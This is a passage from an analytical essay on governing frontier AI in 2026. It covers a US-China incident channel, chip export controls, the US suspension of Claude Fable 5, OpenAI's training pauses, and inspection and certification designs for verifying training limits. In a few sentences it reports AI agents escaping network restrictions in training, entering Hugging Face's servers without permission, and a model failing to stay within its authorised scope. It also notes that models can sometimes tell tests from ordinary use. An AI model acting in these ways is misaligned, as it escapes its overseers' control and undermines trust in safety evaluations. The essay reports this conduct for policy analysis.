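An agreement between the United States and China is a good starting point because most of the computing power for frontier AI is in these two countries, so it would cover most frontier training. Each country has something to offer the other, and they can discuss embarrassing incidents without 191 other governments present. The Trump administration can also accept a bilateral channel while rejecting global governance. China's foreign ministry supports the dialogue but calls the UN the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

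Bessent gave another reason in May, saying the talks were possible "because we are in the lead" (quoted in Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). If he is right, American interest could fade as China catches up, which is when both sides would most need to avoid misunderstandings. Interest could also grow, since the United States and the Soviet Union reached their main nuclear agreements once neither could ignore the other's arsenal.

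The UN's Global Dialogue also lets states exchange views on AI, and it is known to have met. The bilateral agreement adds a promise of a fast, private way to report incidents. This is valuable because no UN body offers such a service for frontier models, but the two sides have yet to deliver it.

Other countries would gain something from a working channel, because a war between the United States and China that started with a misread intrusion would hurt them too. But the channel would not give them a right to be warned. If the agent in the example had entered a power company in Chile, neither government would have to warn Chile. The United States and China could also choose a threshold for warnings that suits large states with strong cyber defences but leaves out intrusions that would be serious for Barbados.

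Privacy makes honest reports more likely, but it also keeps lessons from people who could use them. Researchers and the UN's Scientific Panel learned a great deal from the published accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion. If the two governments handled the next intrusion privately, other developers might repeat the mistake that led to it. The governments could publish the technical causes after a delay, without naming the company or the target, though neither has offered to.

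The arrangement may not last either. It depends heavily on the two presidents' good relationship, and it is part of trade talks held under a truce that expires on 10 January 2027. China cut off several military and climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. A future dispute over Taiwan or chips could close the AI channel in the same way, just when the risk of mistaking an accident for an attack is rising.

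## Which decisions remain with national governments and companies?

A company usually decides whether to continue training a frontier model, who may test it and when customers get it, and usually only the company's own government can overrule those decisions. They have to be made whether or not the United States and China ever use their incident channel.

### Where the computing power is

According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025 and China had 15%, which leaves 10% for all other countries. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found the same American and Chinese shares in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They searched public sources for large groups of AI chips on a single site and added up the theoretical maximum speed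 of the chips in each country. They estimate that they found only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, but they think the split between countries is roughly right.

These shares show where the machines are, which isn't always where their users are. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count as Malaysian. Location still matters because the host government can inspect the data center or cut off its electricity.

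Companies own most of these machines. Their share of the total rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, Pilz and colleagues found. According to the United Nations report, private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. American institutions made 59 of that year's notable models, Chinese institutions made 35, and the rest of the world made 13.

A few other governments have influence through the chip supply. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures most of those chips, largely in Taiwan. The Netherlands or Taiwan could slow almost everyone's training by refusing exports, but neither could decide which model a company in California trains next.

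### American controls on chips

The US government's powers are strongest at the first stage, the supply of chips. Companies already needed a licence to export advanced AI chips to Chinese firms, but a Chinese firm could often rent the same chips in a third country. The Commerce Department tried to close this gap with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

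Exporters now need a licence if they know chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Russia, Iran or about twenty other places. The limit equals roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would take more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations in California's threshold. The limit is far below what frontier training needs, so it will also affect smaller experiments and ordinary commercial services.

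The rule also applies to chips that left the United States long ago. A foreign data centre may need permission if it starts renting its existing chips to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand also need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. A Brazilian company could therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same city can import without one.

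A court might not accept all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Commerce had previously told companies that renting out computing power was not an export. Commerce had also backed a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it.

### From training to release in the United States

An American company needs no general federal licence to train a frontier model. President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

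US federal testing of AI models before release is voluntary. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, can suggest fixes but can't delay a release.

Trump added a second arrangement with Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. He gave the Treasury and security agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm. The agencies would use the test to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that the final order creates no licensing requirement.

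This test covers only some of the dangers. The agencies would have no reason to designate a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model just to pass, but it also prevents foreign governments from learning why the agencies designated a model. According to TechTarget (2026), participation may not always be voluntary in practice, particularly for companies that want government contracts.

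On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. The auditors could still have some effect, because a company that ignored their written warning would find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

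State legislatures have passed firmer rules. California can fine frontier developers up to $1 million for violating its rules on safety frameworks and incident reports if their annual revenue is above $500 million. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that discriminates against workers or job applicants. That law affects a frontier model only once an employer uses it for employment decisions.

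Neither California nor New York requires a developer to get approval before it releases a model. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Even the weaker laws may not last, because in December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

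### Content checks in China and voluntary tests in Britain

Since August 2023, China has required companies to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, officials treat the filing as permission to launch.

Much of the assessment concerns content. The main technical standard asks companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions about prohibited material, from calls to overthrow the government to ethnic discrimination. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. A developer can learn a lot from these tests about whether its chatbot will produce prohibited political content, but very little about whether it can break into a power company's network.

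The 2023 rules also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover training, most internal use, or services that a Chinese company sells only abroad. Chinese regulators could still use other laws against a dangerous project, and they have more informal influence over companies than American regulators do.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for abilities that the Chinese standard mostly leaves out, such as those useful for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so its testers may know more about a model's dangers than Chinese officials do. But developers submit their models voluntarily, and the UK has no general licensing law that would let the institute keep a model off the market, as Chinese officials can. The government said in July 2024 that it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most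 powerful models, but its AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier models.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed his voluntary scheme, his administration stopped foreigners from using two of the world's most capable models. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards meant to prevent people from using it to hack.

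| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks before 9 June | Anthropic, with American, British and private testers | Tried to break Fable's safeguards |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Released Fable 5 |
| 12 June | US Commerce Department | Required a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic | Turned off both models for all customers |
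| 26 June | US Commerce Department | Let selected partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | US Commerce Department | Withdrew the licence requirement |
| 1 July | Anthropic | Restored access to both models |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He required a licence for access by "any 'foreign person' wherever located" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The worldwide shutdown was formally Anthropic's decision, but the government had left it little choice.

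According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the dispute began when an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable's safeguards and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. Officials feared that hackers could use the method. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that the flaws found were minor and that other public models could find them too.

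Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the problem small. But no developer has safeguards that stop every attempt to get around them, as the company had warned when it released the model. If officials suspended a model whenever someone found a narrow way around its safeguards, they might have to suspend every model. A better test would be how much more a criminal could do with Fable than with the models already on sale. Lutnick's letter was not detailed enough to show whether officials had made that comparison.

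A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that government officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). If so, they changed their minds within three days.

### Was an export law the right tool?

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick relied on. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in a regulation, lets Commerce require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

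Export law is poorly suited to cloud services. When a doctor in Nairobi uses a closed model, she sends questions to a data centre and receives answers, but the model's weights stay there. Export control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover this kind of remote access. The Commerce Department could argue that the danger comes from the model's abilities, which a foreign spy can use just as well remotely. That is a sensible reason for Congress to change the law, but it doesn't show that existing law covers such access.

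The order was also unusually broad. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce regularly sends companies such private letters, typically about sales of chip technology to particular customers in China. This letter covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States or working at Anthropic.

Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks, according to DW. He wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Those interests may differ from a foreign customer's.

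The suspension probably also made the voluntary scheme harder to refuse. On 26 June another developer announced that it had shown its next models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners, which it called a short-term step. No law required the company to agree, but it had just seen the suspension affect a competitor.

Britain's institute helped test Fable before its release, but neither the reported letters nor Anthropic's statements mention any foreign government taking part in the decision to suspend or restore the model. If the product that reads scans for the hospital in country C had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped working overnight, and C's health regulator could neither have prevented this nor appealed against it. The vendor might then switch to an open-weight model to avoid another suspension, but nobody could withdraw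 that model if it proved dangerous.

### What OpenAI decided by itself

Later that summer OpenAI stopped some of its own work without a government order. On 18 August it said it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepared its latest models for release, Axios reported. It also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. In September, after an agent got past the network restrictions in a training run, OpenAI paused other training and tests in which its most capable models could use tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to AP.

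OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision is good evidence that a developer's own tests can change its plans, even when delay is expensive.

OpenAI's pause in training is weaker evidence that companies can be left to regulate themselves. OpenAI ran the tests, decided what counted as failure and kept control over when to resume. Other countries had no independent way to confirm that the training had stopped, and competitors had no duty to stop theirs. OpenAI was also under heavy public pressure after the Hugging Face intrusion, and might not have made the same choice without it.

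Companies' promises don't reliably predict what they will do either. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its safety policy's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Yet in August it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A company may therefore pause when no promise requires it to, and it may drop a promise before the time when pausing would hurt the company most.

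The US government would have found it harder to order OpenAI's pauses than to order the Fable suspension, because Lutnick's power concerned foreigners' access to a model. He could have disrupted Astra by requiring a licence for OpenAI's foreign employees to work on it, but American staff could have continued training the model.

### Is national control more accountable?

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, gave the Security Council a democratic argument for national rules. California's law supports that argument fairly well, because elected legislators debated the law in public and anyone can read it.

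The Fable order supports that case much less. The government did not publish Lutnick's letter, so Americans learned its contents from Anthropic and from journalists who had seen copies. Congress had exempted most decisions under the export law from ordinary court review, though Anthropic could still have argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers. The secrecy also encouraged suspicion. Months earlier, the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Some observers wondered whether officials were singling it out again. They may have been wrong, but the government could not easily show that without publishing its reasons.

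National control can therefore be more accountable, but only if officials act under public rules and have to explain their decisions. Anthropic itself argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Congress could create such a process without giving any power to an international body.

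Even a perfect American statute would not give the hospital's patients in country C a vote. Their government can speak at the Global Dialogue, but that does not oblige Lutnick to consult it. The November chip rule gives outsiders slightly more say, because foreign companies and governments can submit comments until 19 January 2027. However, the rule took effect two months before that deadline, and Commerce can reject their proposals.

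A reasonable objection to giving other countries a larger say is that consultation takes time. If the method for bypassing Fable's safeguards had been as dangerous as officials feared, consulting 190 governments before acting would have been reckless. But the United States could suspend a model first and tell foreign regulators the same day. It could also publish its reasons once the flaw was fixed, and allow hospitals a short transition where the risk permitted. These steps would add little burden and would not give another country a veto.

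Other governments often hope to gain influence by building their own data centres. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN's enthusiasm for spreading AI could make these governments more dependent, because the money, equipment and expertise would come largely from the same technology companies. The chip rule supports this concern. A Malaysian firm could own a data centre, employ local engineers and pay for every chip, and still need a US licence to rent a large enough number of those chips to a Chinese customer.

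## Could an international body verify and limit frontier training?

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance ..." for setting the pace of automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research that produces better ones. By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

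*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers of the open letter wanted the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI supported the letter as a company, saying in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that it believed AI might one day accelerate frontier development so much that the world would need to pace it.

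In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the idea to AI companies. Suppose two developers would both like six more months for safety work. If only one pauses, it loses customers and staff to the other, and neither can see inside the other's data centres. A body that could confirm both pauses would remove the fear of secret cheating, but each developer would still be tempted to cheat openly, so the body would also need a way to penalise cheating.

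### Inspectors, certified regulators or a joint laboratory

Researchers have proposed three main kinds of international body for frontier development, and each needs a different amount of consent.

The most intrusive proposals would send inspectors to data centres, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends them to nuclear sites. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of this kind for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and had to approve and monitor any run between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia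 H100 chips, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored site.

These limits are far below the frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so nobody could legally train another like it, although people could keep using the existing one. In 2023, Ho and colleagues considered milder monitoring, starting with states reporting on their own compliance. Inspections would require a treaty and national laws that let inspectors into private buildings, at least in the United States and China. MIRI's researchers conceded in 2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. If both became worried enough, the researchers expect the two governments could bring in nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure or, if necessary, by imposing sanctions.

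A certification body would inspect governments instead. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose rules and enforcement meet common standards. Members would ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) adds that a few major players could start the organisation and use trade pressure to bring in the rest. Both proposals exclude AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

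Suppose country C, where the hospital uses software to read scans, joins this organisation. Country A, where a company trains the underlying model, has no rule on testing and fails to get a certificate, so C must keep the product out. A's company would lobby its government for a testing rule if enough of its customers were in member countries, but C's hospital would have to manage without the software in the meantime. The threat is much weaker if A is the United States, because American companies design most of the chips that members would refuse to sell, and few governments want a trade dispute with Washington. Certification would therefore help spread a standard that the United States and China had already accepted, but would do little to make them accept one.

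The import ban would also be hard to apply, because AI leaves no trace in many goods. A customs officer can look up which model a medical product contains, but she can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a water pump.

A joint laboratory would need the least consent, because it could start with a handful of willing governments and companies. Ho and colleagues describe one version modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where leading researchers would get computing power and access to advanced models to work on safety. Another version would build or buy powerful AI and share it with countries that lack it. Companies might hesitate to join because visiting researchers could copy a model or learn how to reproduce it. But researchers designing evaluations need only the kind of access that customers have, and those studying a model's inner workings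 can often use an older model.

| Design | What it would do about training | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Check chips and training runs against an agreed rule | Every state with enough chips to break the rule, above all the United States and China |
| Certification | Check that national regulators apply common standards, and limit trade with countries that fail | A group of large markets; other states face pressure without having agreed |
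| Joint laboratory | Pool money, chips and researchers | Its members and the companies that share models |

A joint laboratory could limit training elsewhere only if its members agreed to stop their separate frontier projects, and somebody would then have to check that they had stopped. A limit on training therefore needs some kind of inspection, whatever else states create.

*What should be internationalised in AI governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) identifies four reasons for states to cooperate on an AI issue: harm that crosses borders, companies that can move to a country with weaker rules, governments with unequal expertise, and national rules that need to fit together. The paper reviews nine policy areas and finds strong benefits in international oversight of the companies that provide computing power. The first two reasons apply especially well to frontier training, because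 it can endanger people in other countries and a developer can rent chips abroad.

The test shows why states would benefit from cooperating, but not that they should put everything in one organisation. *Fragmentation and the Future* drew on the history of environmental, trade and security agreements and found that a central body can be efficient and politically powerful but also slow and brittle, and that demanding rules are hard to combine with wide membership. This favours starting an inspectorate with the few states that host frontier training.

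### How inspectors would check a training run

Suppose states agree that nobody may use more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, to train a model. A company in country A says it is staying below the limit. Inspectors would need to take five steps to check this claim and respond if it is false.

Governments would first declare their data centres and the chips in them. Counting chips is useful because their number caps how much training anyone can do in a given time. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, one chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 96 days on 30,000 chips. A company using only 5,000 declared chips would need more than a year and a half to exceed the limit.

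No treaty requires such declarations today, but states could begin with new chips fairly easily. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips use, and that ASML and TSMC hold similarly strong positions elsewhere in the supply chain. If those companies' home governments cooperated, inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre.

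The next step is to check whether the declarations are complete, which is harder because companies have already bought millions of chips. Inspectors could compare declarations with sales records, electricity use and satellite images, and interview staff. The research group Epoch AI has traced more than three-quarters of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but inspectors who know a chip's owner may still not know which building it is in. Large data centres are difficult to hide because of their power supply and cooling equipment, but smaller ones can look like ordinary buildings.

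Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of verification to fail as a treaty's limit got lower. The proposals paid less attention to that search than to monitoring known sites. Monitoring a known site costs more at lower limits but stays feasible, because inspectors can deal with each chip individually. If they can't establish what the chips are doing, the operator can switch them off and let the inspectors confirm that they are off.

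Inspectors would then estimate how much training the declared chips had done. The company also uses these chips to serve customers, so it would have to account for its chip-hours much as it accounts for money. For example, it might report that 30,000 chips performed 6 × 10^25 operations of training over 96 days and spent the rest of the time answering customers' questions. A power meter could show that the chips were busy, but not whether they were training a model or answering questions. Inspectors could learn more by rerunning randomly chosen parts of the declared training and checking whether they got the same results.

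*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three technical ways to check these accounts. Security features inside a chip could record its work, outside devices could read the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure signs of activity such as power use. The paper also describes three methods that rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. These are mostly available now, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and whether they will talk. The technical methods need much more research, and until that is done, a determined state could probably get around them.

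Even unintentional measurement errors matter at this scale. If the company's chips perform 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second instead of the assumed 4 × 10^14, the same 30,000 chips could do 1.25 × 10^26 operations in 96 days. The extra 2.5 × 10^25 operations are two and a half times the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. Inspectors whose estimates could be 20% too low might miss a model that the EU would regulate.

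Site visits would resolve some of these doubts, and governments have long used them in other fields. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that the US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, and the other has no right to refuse. No member has ever used that power, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing. An AI treaty should probably make visits routine, so that inspectors can enter without anyone having to accuse a rival.

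The last step is to respond to a breach, which inspectors can report but states have to decide how to penalize. MIRI's draft begins with diplomacy and sanctions and allows members to go further to disrupt a dangerous project. That threat might work against a small country, but it is much less credible against the United States or China, either of which could also veto any Security Council action. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations if they had no technical way to halt one another's chips.

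With existing methods, inspectors allowed into declared sites could give other states fairly good evidence about very large training runs there. They could not rule out hidden sites or determine exactly what every known chip had done. States might accept that uncertainty for a rule requiring developers to test their models, since a missed violation would rarely give a rival a decisive lead. They would want far more certainty before agreeing to stop training, because a rival might continue in secret.

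An international body could be useful without limiting training. Baker and colleagues explain that much of the verification work is the same for many rules, because inspectors always need to identify which model, data and code a developer used. For instance, a treaty could require developers to test every model above a certain size for abilities related to weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely. Inspectors would then check that the developer had run the tests and had released the same model it tested.

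### What better algorithms do to a fixed limit

As developers get the same performance from less computation, a limit on operations becomes a worse substitute for a limit on abilities. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer needs one twenty-seventh of the computation after three years. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would then take about 3.7 × 10^24, which 30,000 chips could perform in less than four days, or about 1,100 chips in 96 days.

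Nobody knows the true rate. A 2024 study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put it at a factor of roughly two to six a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of about six across all the models it covers. For frontier models, its central estimate is about nine, with a range from three to forty. The table shows how much these differences matter after three years.

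| Efficiency gain each year | Operations needed to match a 10^26 model | Chips needed to finish in 96 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3,750 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | about 1,100 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | about 140 |
| 9 times | 1.4 × 10^23 | about 40 |

Inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding 3,750 chips that run together for three months, but forty chips would fit in a small room. A treaty that works well at the slowest rate could therefore be almost impossible to enforce at the fastest, and governments would have to sign it without knowing which rate they faced.

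The estimates may also mislead if applied to every size of model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depended heavily on scale. An earlier estimate put the total gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, but for very small training runs it could be as little as 20-fold. A low treaty limit might therefore weaken more slowly than the table suggests. This is only mildly reassuring, because those small runs used about 10^16 operations, a hundred million times fewer than MIRI's proposed ban would allow.

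Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. If an international body reviewed its limit once a year, a similar advance could make the limit outdated before the next review.

To keep roughly the same abilities out of reach despite a threefold annual gain, the body would have to lower the limit from 10^26 to about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. It would then have to monitor sites with about a thousand chips as well as the largest data centres. That would mean inspecting more universities and ordinary businesses, and hidden sites would be harder to find. A limit defined by a model's abilities would avoid this, but inspectors can't test a model before it is trained, and models can sometimes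 distinguish tests from ordinary use. A more practical rule would use the amount of computation to decide which projects to inspect, and evaluations to decide what the developer may do next.

AI systems that do AI research could make the problem worse. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. He finds that this requires two things to happen fast enough. AI must become able to do a growing share of research tasks, or the remaining human work will slow progress. It must also do more research with each chip, or the chips will be spread too thinly across the tasks it has taken over.

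He estimates a return for each condition, and progress can accelerate only if both are above one. A return above one means that doubling the total research effort more than doubles what AI can contribute to further research. His central estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency estimate is so close to one that a small error could change whether progress accelerates. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations. That share was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

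His model probably overstates the danger under a treaty that capped training, because it leaves out how a shortage of chips for training and experiments might slow research. But a cap on training alone would still let developers run as many AI researchers as their chips allowed. Governments that wanted the cap to last would also have to monitor the use of chips to run AI researchers.

### Should a treaty restrict research?

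MIRI's proposed treaty would restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. MIRI thinks this is necessary because efficiency gains would weaken the treaty's other limits. At the assumed speed, the 16 chips that anyone could own without monitoring would take about five years to reach the banned level of 10^24 operations. If efficiency tripled each year, then after three years the same chips could match a model trained today with 10^24 operations in about 67 days.

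Research is much harder to watch than data centres. Scher (2026) cites a finding that developers needed only a few chips to work out about half of the innovations in two leading models. Inspectors who looked only for large computers would miss that work. But some of the most valuable ideas show their full benefit only in large experiments, which inspectors are more likely to notice. Scher also estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, so the authorities would know roughly whom to talk to.

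He lists 28 ways to check compliance, including regular interviews, sting operations and software that scans a company's code for banned work. Some exist already. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Other methods are not ready, and a few may be unwise. American intelligence agencies use polygraphs to screen staff, for example, but scientists have not shown that the tests are reliable.

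Scher guesses that a legal ban would reduce work on frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level, and calls this speculative. If effort fell to a tenth and progress fell in proportion, a threefold annual gain would shrink to about 12% a year, and a fixed limit on training could last for decades. Progress would probably fall less than effort, because researchers now duplicate much of one another's work. AI systems, which can be copied in minutes, may also replace many of the people inspectors could interview.

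A research ban would be the hardest part of the treaty to accept. Governments have restricted nuclear and chemical weapons research, but much AI research also leads to ordinary products, and a ban broad enough to stop superintelligence could make harmless work illegal. A treaty without a research ban would be useful for less time. It could still be worthwhile if governments used that time to prepare, but a limit on training would not be a permanent solution.

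### How great powers created the nuclear and aviation agencies

The IAEA's history only partly supports the claim that states will accept inspectors when the danger is great enough, although people who propose an AI agency often cite it as proof. In 1946, the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control the most dangerous nuclear activities, with no veto over punishments. Soviet opposition ended the plan. The IAEA grew out of President Eisenhower's more modest 1953 proposal to spread peaceful nuclear technology under international supervision. The Soviet Union resisted at first but then helped to negotiate the agency's statute, and the IAEA began work in 1957.

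The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections became far more widespread after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Both superpowers wanted the treaty because it discouraged other countries from building nuclear weapons, while the five states that already had them did not have to give them up at once or open their weapons plants to inspectors. Most inspections therefore took place in other countries. An AI agency, by contrast, would have to begin with the United States and China, because most frontier training takes place there.

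A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is better evidence that such rivals can accept inspection. They agreed to destroy their medium-range ground-launched missiles, and for 13 years American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The two governments arranged this between themselves, without the IAEA. If the United States and China ever inspect each other's data centres, they may well start the same way, and an international body could join later or handle the other countries.

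Nuclear material is also easier to define than a dangerous training run. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, and that amount stays the same, while the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls about threefold every year. Few businesses need plutonium, whereas a company can use the same chips for a chatbot, a weather forecast or a model that breaks into power grids.

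Hidden sites, however, pose a very similar problem. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA developed an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it. An AI agency could ask for those powers from the start, but governments granted them to the IAEA only after a serious failure.

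The aviation analogy fits certification better. In 1944, the United States invited more than fifty states to Chicago to plan civil aviation after the war, and the conference led to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The United States and Britain disagreed about who should divide up routes and set fares, so they left most of that to later agreements between pairs of states. ICAO's main power was over technical standards, where airlines and governments already had a strong reason to cooperate, because an aircraft can't serve an international route unless the country at the other end lets it land.

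ICAO audits how well governments supervise their airlines, but it can't ground a plane, so enforcement is left to countries with large markets. In 2021, the US aviation regulator decided that Mexico's regulator did not meet ICAO standards, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until the US regulator restored Mexico's rating in 2023. Trager and colleagues want something close to this for AI, and the Mexican case shows that the method can work. But the pressure came from access to the American market, which other governments could not use against the United States.

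The Soviet Union stayed away from the Chicago conference and joined ICAO only in 1970. ICAO could manage without it because a foreign airliner needs permission to enter a country's airspace. AI agents were able to enter Hugging Face's servers without permission, so a great power's absence would weaken an AI organisation much more than it weakened ICAO. ICAO could also base its standards on experience of flying, whereas nobody yet knows which tests show that a frontier model is safe.

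Neither history rules out an AI body, but both suggest that the great powers support an agency when it protects something they already want and takes little control away from them. Washington and Beijing could see common tests or warnings about escaped agents as meeting those conditions. A halt to training would require both governments to give up something they value, and the Trump administration has rejected even much weaker forms of global governance.

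### Secrets, sovereignty, lost benefits and power

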